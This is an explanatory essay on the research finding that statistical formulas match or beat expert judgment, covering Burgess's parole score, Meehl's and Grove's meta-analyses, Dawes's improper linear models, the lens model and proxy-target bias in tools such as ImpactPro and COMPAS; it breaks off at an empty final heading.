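# What the finding that formulas match or beat experts implies for AI decisions in medicine, hiring and public agencies

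## The finding that formulas match or beat experts, and the argument built on it

Since the 1920s, researchers have compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as how a patient will respond to treatment, whether an applicant will finish a course, or whether a prisoner will break the terms of parole. In clinical prediction, a trained professional considers the case and gives an opinion, while in statistical prediction, a clerk puts the recorded facts into a fixed formula. In most comparisons, the formula has done about as well as the professional or better. Machine-learning systems are larger formulas of this kind, so people now cite the old result as a reason to let these systems guide or replace doctors, recruiters, judges and benefit officers.

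The earliest comparison between formula and expert that Grove and Meehl know of is a 1928 study of parole in Illinois (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). The study grew out of a scandal in 1926, when escaping prisoners killed a deputy warden and police searching his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for money and political favours (Stevenson and Cox, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, 2026). The governor appointed a commission to review the system. One of its members, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, built a score to predict how a man would behave after release. He took 21 items from each man's file, such as his offence, age, previous record and work history, scored each item 1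 if it counted in the man's favour and 0 if it did not, and added them up. At the extremes, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five (Recht, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2025).

Prison psychiatrists had also judged the men's prospects, so Burgess could compare the score with their judgments. Paul Meehl, the Minnesota psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* made such comparisons well known, gave different hit rates for the score than Recht does. Meehl's figures appear in the excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

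| Source of the prediction | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, according to Meehl | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's score, according to Recht | 86% | 51% |

In Meehl's figures, each psychiatrist did a little better than the score at predicting which men would succeed and clearly worse at predicting which would fail. In Recht's, the score equals or beats both psychiatrists on both counts. The accounts most likely differ because they use different cutoffs. Recht's figures come from a rule that predicts success for any man with ten points or more. Requiring more points makes predictions of success more reliable and predictions of failure less reliable, and the two rows differ in that direction. The accounts also disagree on the number of psychiatrists, which is two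 in Meehl and Recht but three in Grove and Meehl. Meehl's book gives the sample as 1,000 men, which Grove and Meehl correct to 3,000, a thousand from each of three prisons.

The score gave an answer for every man, whereas the psychiatrists marked an unknown share of cases as doubtful, presumably the hard ones. The score had an advantage too, because Burgess was working backwards from paroles whose outcomes he already knew, which Meehl called "postdiction". Grove and Meehl think this matters little, because the sample was large and Burgess did not try to tune the weights.

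### What Meehl asked

Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula predicts more accurately when both have the same fixed data about a person and there are only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a man violates parole or a student passes. He judged accuracy over many cases, so an expert who spots the one man whose broken leg will keep him from his usual Friday film gets credit for one case. Meehl's question was much narrower than whether formulas are better than people, and Recht notes that he thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

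Clinical judgment is a prediction or decision that an expert forms in their head, by a process nobody has written down as steps. The word "clinical" covers loan officers and parole interviewers as well as doctors. A mechanical rule is any fixed procedure that turns recorded data into a prediction or decision. It need not be based on past outcomes; Recht's example is the income test for a tax credit. A statistical rule, which the older literature calls "actuarial", is a mechanical rule that bases its predictions on how often outcomes followed in past cases. A model is a statistical rule that a computer has learned from data. Models range from logistic regressions, which weight a handful of facts and turn the sum into a probability, to large language models. Most of the classic evidence concerns the simplest mechanical rules. Applying it to large modern models is a reasonable inference, but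 the old studies did not test such models.

Meehl also distinguished collecting data from combining it, and he compared experts with formulas only on the combining. An expert can still collect the data. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) gives the example of a clinician who suspects that a client is suicidal, rates that suspicion on a numerical scale, and uses a formula to combine the rating with the rest of the file.

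Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, in which pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and also rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had seen something real in the slides but lost it when they combined what they saw into an overall rating. This is a reason to change how their observations are combined, not to do without pathologists. In practice, observing and combining can be hard to separate. Dawes and colleagues ask whether an overall impression, entered into a formula as one more item, still counts as data or is already an act of combination, and they do not claim to have a clear answer.

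### What the comparisons found

Meehl drew on between 16 and 20 studies in 1954, depending on how strictly one counts. A typical one followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their grades by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus further test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form from the student and an interview. For women, the two methods did about equally well, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.69 between predicted and actual grades. For men, the correlation was 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counsellors. Meehl called the overall difference not significant in 1954, but Grove and Meehl later called the men's gap significant.

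In all but one of the studies, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better, and Grove and Meehl later concluded that the one exception should have counted as a tie. Meehl was cautious about this result and declined to endorse the sweeping generalisation that another researcher had already made. The studies covered only three kinds of outcome (success in training, reoffending, and recovery from psychosis), he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and some of the formulas took their weights from the same people whose outcomes they then predicted.

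The largest later test is a meta-analysis, a pooled statistical summary of many studies, that William Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. Grove and Meehl had summarised it in 1996. Grove's team looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions about health or human behaviour and reported how accurate each was. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The experts included psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers, physicians, parole board members and admissions committees, with experience ranging from none to many years. The tasks included diagnosis, prognosis, and predicting treatment outcomes, success in training or at work, violence, parole violation and business bankruptcy. The mechanical methods ranged from a cut-off on a single variable to early artificial intelligence.

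The team left out comparisons in which experts could decline to predict while the rule had to predict for everyone, because the experts might have skipped the difficult cases. By that standard, Burgess's own study is weak evidence. The team also required that both sides have the same information, or that one side have a subset of what the other had. In most of the studies the expert had more information than the rule, and the rule never had more. This favored the experts, so a win or a tie for the rule is stronger evidence in its favor.

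The team took the median gap between expert and rule in each study, and counted the study for one side only if the gap reached a set size. Grove and Meehl illustrate that size with an expert who is right 50% of the time and a rule that is right 60% of the time. (Recht puts the threshold at about five percentage points, which does not fit their example.) By this count, 64 studies favoured the rule, 64 were about level and 8 favoured the expert. Recht gives the shares in the 2000 publication as 46%, 48% and just under 6%, which would result from moving one study from the first group to the second. Neither training nor experience made much difference to how well the experts did.

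Ægisdóttir and colleagues carried out the other main meta-analysis, which they wrote for counselling psychologists. It is smaller and, according to Recht, looks specifically at statistical rules. Recht reports that, of 48 predictions, 52% favoured the statistical rule, 38% were about level and 10% favoured the clinician. The experts did somewhat better here than in Grove's collection, though that 10% is about five predictions.

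So "match or beat" is the accurate phrase, since nearly half the studies in the larger collection were ties. Grove and Meehl would count ties in the formula's favor, because a formula generally costs less than an expert. That is fair for a tally that a clerk can do on paper, but less clearly so for a model that needs a staff of engineers to keep it up to date, an expense that Recht stresses.

A rule can beat experts and still predict rather badly. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects. None of their ratings predicted what happened over the following year; the highest correlation with any outcome was 0.06. A rule using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which still accounted for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. In a study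 of bankruptcy, loan officers and a formula both predicted well, and the gap between them was smaller. The loan officers correctly classified 74% of firms and the formula 82%.

Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the eight studies favouring experts, and attributed them to chance and the experts' extra information. Three years earlier, Dawes and colleagues had thought exceptions more likely in medicine, where the doctor had usually examined the patient. In one study, an intensive-care specialist predicted better than APACHE-II, a score for the severity of illness, but the specialist had taken the history and done the physical examination. Dawes and colleagues reply that whatever the doctor noticed could be added to the rule, and a successor score, APACHE-III, later predicted better than doctors which patients would survive to leave hospital. This seems right about the science. But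 when a hospital chooses between its current doctors and the score available this year, the doctor at the bedside has information the score lacks, because no experimenter has limited both to the same data.

A hit rate also depends on the threshold, the predicted risk above which a decision changes, as the two versions of Burgess's figures suggest. Studies of current models therefore often report two measures that do not need a threshold. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model with an AUC of 0.7 compared a man who later broke parole with one who did not, it would give the man who broke parole the higher risk seven times in ten. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the rates at which outcomes occur. If a model is well calibrated,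 about 30 in every 100 men with a predicted risk of 30% will violate parole. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every predicted risk would leave their order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

### From the finding to deployment

Meehl and his colleagues saw the choice of method as an ethical matter. Meehl wrote in 1986 that it is not sound ethical practice for a psychologist to forecast something important about a patient or a prisoner by the less accurate method and charge ten times as much for it, even if that method feels warmer to the psychologist. Grove and Meehl went further and accused many clinicians of unethical behaviour. Their accusation has force because, wherever a rule really is more accurate, keeping to unaided judgment out of a preference for the human touch means more wrong diagnoses and more people in prison who could safely have gone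 home.

But to get from the research finding to the conclusion that an institution should rely on a model takes seven premises.

1. Rules predict at least as well as experts on the same data.
2. The model predicts what the decision should turn on.
3. It beats the people it would replace, on the cases it will face.
4. Its accuracy lasts in use.
5. The way people use it preserves the gain.
6. Its remaining errors fall no more harmfully than the experts' errors did.
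7. Those affected can still obtain reasons, correction and someone answerable.

The two meta-analyses strongly support the first premise but bear only indirectly on the other six. The history of Burgess's score shows how many questions that leaves unanswered. Illinois introduced the score in its prisons in 1933. Nearly all of its 21 items used information from around the time of sentencing, so, as Stevenson and Cox argue, it could hardly reflect whether a man had reformed. No hit rate can settle whether a parole board should care only about risk. Burgess had tested the score on men the state had released, so he had no outcomes for the men it had kept in prison. Two prisons used the score unchanged from 1934 until at least 1940, and a third used it into the 1950s. The items included the nationality of a man's father and the man's own "social type", with labels such as hobo and ne'er-do-well.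 A wrong or prejudiced label would have lost him a point each time.

But the score was meant to improve on a system in which officials sold parole. Recht presents Burgess as a reformer who wanted decisions to be fairer and less political. Stevenson and Cox point out that he belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and place him among those who defended parole partly as a way to hold habitual criminals for longer. Both descriptions may well be true, and his motives don't change how the score is calculated.

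An admissions formula at the University of Oregon makes a better case for rules, at least on openness. Robyn Dawes found that a cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the psychology department's committee went on to reject, without removing anyone it accepted. The department adopted the cut-off and later published its formula, along with the chances of admission at each score above the line, so that applicants with no prospect could avoid the trouble and fee of applying. Few committees give applicants that much information. To check the cut-off, Dawes secretly passed some applicants from below the line to his colleagues, and none received a rating high enough to have a chance of admission. This was good evidence that the formula reproduced the committee's rejections, but it could not show whether the rejected applicants would have done badly as students.

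How important each premise is depends on whether the model replaces an expert or advises one. When a model replaces the expert, its output is the decision, so nobody can misapply its advice or notice an absurd result. That makes it especially important to compare the model with the people it replaced and to have a way to correct mistakes. When a model advises, as Burgess's score did, a person still decides, so the relevant measure is how accurate the person and the model are together.

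In early studies, people who were given a simple rule to help them make judgments did worse than the rule alone. In one experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, people had to pick which of several baseball players had won an award, and the researchers told them, correctly, that a simple rule about team standings was right 70% of the time. People who knew more about baseball and people who knew less were both right less often than the rule. The more knowledgeable group did worse of the two, apparently because they used the rule less often. Experts who had a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis on a personality test also did worse than the rule. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tried this in only a few settings.

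One of the studies in Meehl's book gives a more mixed picture. Fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 college freshmen. Those who saw the formula's prediction first tended to end up less accurate than the formula, although the difference was of borderline significance. But the weaker forecasters did as well as the good ones when they were allowed to use the statistical table. Advice from a model can therefore make an expert more accurate, but still less accurate than the model alone. Whether a college would count that as a gain depends on whether it would otherwise rely on its counsellors alone or have a clerk run the equation.

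## Why a statistical rule tends to match or beat an expert

The two meta-analyses show that rules usually predict at least as well as experts, but not why. A hospital or parole board that knows the reasons can check whether they apply to a new model before extending the finding to it.

One reason is noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, either between experts or within one expert over time. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a study in which 208 criminal judges recommended sentences for the same 16 invented cases. For one case, the average recommendation was 1.1 years in prison, but one judge recommended 15 years. Some of this variation occurs because some judges are harsher than others in general, and some because judges react differently to particular features of a case. A single judge also varies from day to day,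 though according to the book this is often a small part of the total.

A fixed formula has no noise of this kind, since it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same record. It can still be biased, meaning wrong in a consistent direction. If error is measured as the squared distance from the right answer, average error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, so removing the noise improves accuracy even when the bias stays the same.

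### What an expert's accuracy depends on

Psychologists estimate what inconsistency costs with the lens model, which grew out of work by Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. They take the recorded facts about each case, which they call cues, and fit two weighted sums to them. One sum predicts the outcome as well as any weighted sum of those cues can. The other predicts what the expert will say. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two. In words, it is:

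accuracy = predictability × matching × consistency + a remainder

In symbols:

r = Rₑ × G × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Every term is a correlation, so 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

- Accuracy (r) is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- Predictability (Rₑ) is how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes.
- Matching (G) is how closely the weighted sum that imitates the expert agrees with the one that predicts the outcomes.
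- Consistency (Rₛ) is how closely the expert's actual judgments follow the weighted sum that imitates them.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the expert picks up something real that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

Accuracy depends mainly on the product of predictability, matching and consistency, so an expert with good weights still loses accuracy by applying them unevenly. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results for 259 judgment tasks, with about 320,000 judgments by people ranging from novices to experts. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249.) On average, predictability was 0.79, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and accuracy 0.55. If everyone had applied their own weights with perfect consistency, average accuracy would have been 0.64. People also weighted cues less well when there were more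 of them, with matching averaging 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more.

### A model that beats the expert it copies

If inconsistency makes experts less accurate, a formula that imitates an expert should predict better than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this with a task that seemed to favour clinicians. They had to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire scored on 11 scales. Many clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern across the scales, which a weighted sum would miss.

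Meehl had gathered the profiles of 861 patients with clear diagnoses from seven hospitals and clinics, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated each profile from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scales that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the resulting formula's ratings matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist's own. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

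In the lens equation, his figures for the typical psychologist are 0.46 for predictability, 0.68 for matching and 0.77 for consistency. Multiplying the first two gives 0.31, the copy's accuracy. Multiplying that by consistency gives 0.24, so inconsistency lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07. The remainder added a little under 0.05, which suggests that the psychologists did see something real in the patterns, but this gain was smaller than the loss from inconsistency.

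Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) called noise the only plausible explanation for the copies' success. That is slightly too strong, because the lens model also counts experts as inconsistent if they steadily follow a strategy that no weighted sum can imitate. But another of Goldberg's results supports the noise explanation. When he averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the correlation with the diagnoses rose to 0.35, and a copy of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the noise, so the copy had less to remove, and it lost whatever the group had seen in the patterns. An institution that can get several independent opinions on each case can therefore gain some of a formula's advantage without using one.

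The effect also appears beyond this questionnaire. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) found that copies look even better after a correction for measurement error, and economists have since seen a similar result among bail judges. But a copy keeps any mistake the expert makes consistently. If every psychologist gave too much weight to the same scale, all 29 copies would too. A modern model that learns from experts' past decisions, without data on what happened afterwards, has the same limitation.

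### Why rough weights are enough

Robyn Dawes, whose admissions cut-off Oregon adopted, doubted that these results meant each copy had kept the expert's wisdom and removed the inconsistency. If the experts' weights were wise, they should beat random weights. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several tasks, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction. Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports the results for five studies as average correlations with the true outcomes.

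| Task | People | Copies of them | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
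| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The random weights did about as well as the copies or better in four of the five studies, and equal weights beat the copies in all five. So the experts were useful mostly for knowing which facts to look at and whether each was a good or bad sign. Their views on how much each fact should count added little.

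Rough weights work because changing the weights changes the predictions surprisingly little. Suppose an admissions office puts test scores and grades on a common scale and compares a formula that counts grades double with one that counts test scores double. If scores and grades are unrelated, the two formulas' results still have a correlation of 0.80. If scores and grades have a correlation of 0.5, which is more realistic, the correlation between the formulas' results rises to 0.93. The common scale is essential because a test score in the hundreds would otherwise outweigh a grade average between 3 and 4. Each cue must also count in the right direction, because a formula that counted good grades against an applicant would give very different results.

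Equal weights also have the advantage that nobody has to estimate them, whereas fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 past cases per cue before expecting fitted weights to do better on new cases, and the results in his table fit this fairly well. The psychiatric study had 861 patients for 11 scales, or 78 per scale, and fitted weights predicted clearly better. The study of Illinois grades had 90 students for 10 cues, or 9 per cue, and equal weights predicted better.

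The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee is uncertain because it comes from only 23 students, as the committee had changed its rating scale. The bankruptcy study may also be an exception to the success of the copies, since copies of the loan officers classified 72% of firms correctly and the officers themselves 74%. Goldberg then found that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after he rescaled them, 72% of the copies beat the officers they imitated. Whether a formula wins can therefore depend on which cues are chosen and how they are turned into numbers, and both depend on people who know the subject. In this study, though, the ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have classified 80% of the firms correctly.

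### The best possible rule

Noise and poor weighting are facts about people that studies have to establish. Recht makes a different kind of argument, that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. His derivation, adapted from a standard argument in decision theory, goes as follows.

1. Fix in advance what goes into each person's record and how to score a prediction. People with identical records must get the same prediction.
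2. Sort people into groups with identical records. The overall average score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by their size.
3. In any one group, call the share of people who have the outcome q, and call the prediction p. The group's average score is q times the score for predicting p when the outcome happens, plus (1 − q) times the score for predicting p when it does not.
4. The best p for the group therefore depends only on q and the scoring method. Choosing the best p for every group gives the best possible overall average.

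The Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If everyone in a group is given the same predicted probability p, and the outcome happens for a fraction q of them, the group's average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the prediction, and it is zero only when p equals q, so the best prediction is the group's own outcome rate.

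Suppose that 30% of a group of patients with identical records will relapse. A rule that predicts 0.30 for every patient has a mean squared error of 0.21. If a clinician predicts 0.10 for half of them and 0.50 for the other half, and the choice is unrelated to who relapses, each prediction is 0.20 away from the true rate. That adds 0.20 squared, or 0.04, and raises the error to 0.25. But if the clinician has noticed something outside the records, so that 10% of the first half and 50% of the second half do relapse, the same predictions have an error of 0.17, which is lower than the rule's.

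Between these extremes, if there really is a low-risk half and a high-risk half, a clinician who predicts 0.10 and 0.50 must put three patients in four into the correct half just to equal the rule's score of 0.21. A clinician who places 70% correctly has useful information but still does worse than the rule, because those predictions are too extreme for that level of accuracy. One who places 75% correctly and predicts 0.20 and 0.40 would score 0.20, slightly better than the rule. A rule could reach the same score if the record it used included the clinician's opinion of whether each patient was high or low risk.

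The derivation is correct, but it proves less than "almost by definition" suggests. It identifies the best rule for someone who already knows each group's outcome rate, but in practice people have to estimate those rates from past cases. If a hospital estimates the relapse rate from only five earlier patients, its rule will score about 0.25 on average, no better than the clinician who guessed. With 50 earlier patients, it will score about 0.21. Gaps in the records can also make the rule less accurate, as Recht acknowledges, and so can a change in the rate after it was measured.

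Sorting people into identical groups also quickly becomes impossible as items are added. Burgess's parole score had 21 yes-or-no items, which allow about two million different records, and he had only 3,000 men. Many would have had no exact match, and the outcome rate in a group of one is either 0% or 100%. Burgess therefore needed an assumption, and he assumed that every item counted the same. Dawes's results are evidence that this assumption usually does little harm, though Recht's proof does not show that it was a good one.

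The proof also doesn't show that experts must do worse. A clinician who knew the outcome rates and stuck to them would tie with the best rule, and in nearly half the studies in Grove's collection, experts and rules did about equally well. The argument for rules over experts on the same data rests on both the proof and the evidence that people's judgments are noisy. It is strong when there are many past cases and few facts in each record, and weaker otherwise.

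Some critics object to applying a group's rate to one person at all. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so, because he will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint in medicine: if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is no guide either. Hill seems right that nobody can predict without comparing cases. But his reply doesn't settle which past cases to use, and an expert may know that the obvious group is the wrong comparison.

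### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

In a broken-leg case, like that of Meehl's injured filmgoer, there is a rare and decisive fact that the rule does not take into account. Meehl accepted that clinicians can spot such facts, but he insisted that someone should count how often they are right when they say "this one is different", because their confidence is not enough. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate.

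Gary Klein, who wrote the 2009 article with Kahneman, had spent his career studying skilled experts. He and his colleagues found that fire commanders rarely compared options. A commander recognised the type of fire, thought of one plan, imagined how it would go, and changed it only if something seemed likely to go wrong. Other researchers studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew. When the researchers interviewed them about particular babies, the nurses described a list of signs, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers later used these signs to train new nurses.

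This is good evidence that experts can see things nobody has written down, but it does not show that they combine what they see better than a formula would. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, and the account of the nurses includes no comparison with a formula. The fire commanders, by contrast, had to think of a plan, an open-ended task that Meehl never claimed formulas could do.

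Kahneman and Klein, who expected to disagree but mostly did not, concluded that whether to trust an intuition depends on how predictable the setting is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learning requires immediate, accurate feedback. The nurses' work seems to meet these conditions, since infection has real signs and blood tests soon show whether a nurse was right. A parole interviewer's work does not meet them, because the outcomes are hard to predict and arrive months later, if the interviewer hears about them at all.

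Experts who become skilled under these conditions will not necessarily beat a model, because a model can also learn in a predictable setting with good feedback, provided that someone records the signs. Where the signs are weak, a formula can still gain a little accuracy by using them consistently, while a person may see patterns that are not there. Experts are most likely to beat a model where the decisive signs can be learned but are missing from the record.

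The lens studies give this some support. Dawes and colleagues said that whatever is left in an expert's judgment after removing the weighted sum has no relation to accuracy, but Karelaia and Hogarth's larger collection suggests a small one. Their average for C, which measures this relation, was only 0.03 when researchers gave people the cues but 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves, presumably because they used information the researchers had not recorded.

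The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues defend human judgment by arguing that people rely on simple shortcuts that suit the situations they usually face and often work very well. An online notebook entry, *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), lists possible ways to reconcile this with Meehl's findings. The experiments on clinicians may be too artificial, clinical work may be unlike the situations in which shortcuts succeed, or clinicians may be doing as well as anyone can with limited time and no calculator. The entry leaves the question open. The first explanation looks the weakest, because Karelaia and Hogarth found little difference in overall accuracy between laboratory and field studies. Gigerenzer's view may also conflict less with Meehl's findings than it seems to, because a shortcut that someone writes down and follows every time is a mechanical rule, like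 the ratio of assets to liabilities that beat most of the loan officers.

### What newer models change

In most of the older studies, people made the observations and a formula combined them. Models can now take in a scan or a page of notes directly. Recht points out that in 1986 Meehl still described computers as barely able to recognise printed characters, whereas language models can now process detailed health records. This removes part of the expert's advantage, because much of what only the doctor used to know is now in a form that a model can use. If the notes mention a broken leg, the model can take it into account, but it may still not give it the right weight, because a rare fact appears in few past cases.

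Dawes's argument for rough weights depends on an expert choosing a few facts and knowing whether each is a good or a bad sign, so it does not apply to large image models. Nobody can say in advance whether a bright pixel in one corner of an X-ray is a good or a bad sign, so a model has to learn this from many cases. It may then find patterns that no weighted sum could capture, but it may also learn coincidences in its data. A points score with equal weights carries little risk of that error. The old studies therefore support a short checklist more strongly than a large image model, which needs its own evidence.

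Language models are also not always as consistent as a formula, which gives the same answer every time it gets the same inputs. Many generate their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same file, and a small change in the wording of the question can change the answer too. An institution that wants to use a model to get rid of noise would need to run the same cases through it repeatedly and see how much the answers vary.

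Neither an expert nor a statistical model can use facts that do not exist yet. Dawes and colleagues give the example of a parolee who happens to meet old friends in his first few days out of jail. Those meetings may affect whether he goes back more than anything in his file does, but they happen after the parole hearing.

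## Whether the model predicts what the decision is for

Studies that compare formulas with experts score both against the same recorded outcome, such as a parole violation or a first-year grade average. They assume this outcome is what matters. A parole board wants to know whether a parolee will commit another crime, but its files show only whether past parolees were caught.

A model's target is the recorded outcome that its developers train it to predict. When an institution doesn't record what it cares about, the developers use a proxy, which is something recorded that they expect to rise and fall with it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compared the purpose and target of eight systems, including these five.

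| System | What the institution wants to know | Target |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, for American courts | How risky it is to release a defendant before trial | Rearrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, for a county child-welfare agency | Whether a child is being mistreated | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years |
| Navigate, for universities | Whether a student will drop out | Varies, for example enrolment the following autumn |
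| Upstart, for lenders | Whether an applicant is creditworthy | Repayment or future salary |
| ImpactPro, for health systems | How much medical care a patient needs | Health-care costs |

A study of accuracy tests only how well a model predicts its chosen outcome. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) treat whether that outcome matches the purpose of the decision as a question of validity, psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They want institutions to ask this question before anyone builds a model.

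### A health programme that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use models to choose patients for them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such model, which Wang and colleagues identify as ImpactPro, at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for patients who scored lower but above the 55th percentile.

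The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and they knew what the model was trained to predict. Outsiders seldom get all of this for a commercial model. With this information, the researchers could compare each patient's score with both the patient's costs the following year and how ill the patient was.

The model predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But its scores were a poor measure of how ill patients were. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

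Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers looked to other explanations, such as difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors treating Black patients differently. The developers had excluded race from the model's inputs, but this didn't prevent the bias, which came from using cost as the target.

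To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, one at a time, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of automatic candidates from 17.7% to 46.5%. News reports often quote the second figure, but the simulation used data on how ill patients turned out to be, which no model has in advance.

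In a more practical test, the researchers changed the target. They trained three new models in the same way, one each for total cost, avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. All three predicted one another's targets reasonably well. The largest loss was in predicting cost. The 3% of patients ranked highest by predicted cost accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the 3% ranked highest by predicted illness. But a model aimed at illness would pick out twice as many Black patients, according to Benjamin (2019) in *Assessing risk, automating racism*. A model that accounts for both health and spending also reduces the bias significantly, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health-policy foundation, so a hospital need not ignore cost altogether.

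Cost was an understandable choice, because the programme was partly meant to save money and sicker patients cost more on average. The whole industry used it, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading models, it ranked them by how well they predicted cost. The worry is that a more accurate model would have ranked higher without being any fairer to sick Black patients. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health. A condition appears in the record only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap in health may be wider than the study found.

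### Arrests and crimes

Criminal justice has a similar problem that is harder to fix. In their review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that the tools courts use predict rearrest, a new conviction or failure to appear. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and Wang and colleagues argue that arrests overstate offending by Black people because police watch them more closely.

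Suppose courts release 1,000 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods, and 200 from each commit another crime. If police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, the rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. A perfectly calibrated model of rearrest would give people from the first neighbourhood twice the risk of people from the second, although they are equally likely to reoffend. Checking the model against arrest records would not reveal this problem.

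The hospital researchers could use laboratory results as a second measure of health, but courts have no second measure that would reveal undetected crime. The distortion is probably smaller for serious violence than for drug possession, because police tend to investigate serious violence wherever it happens. Failure to appear is a better target in this respect, since a court knows who came. But it still groups defendants who fled with those who forgot the date and might have come if reminded.

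### Predicting an outcome and predicting what an action will do

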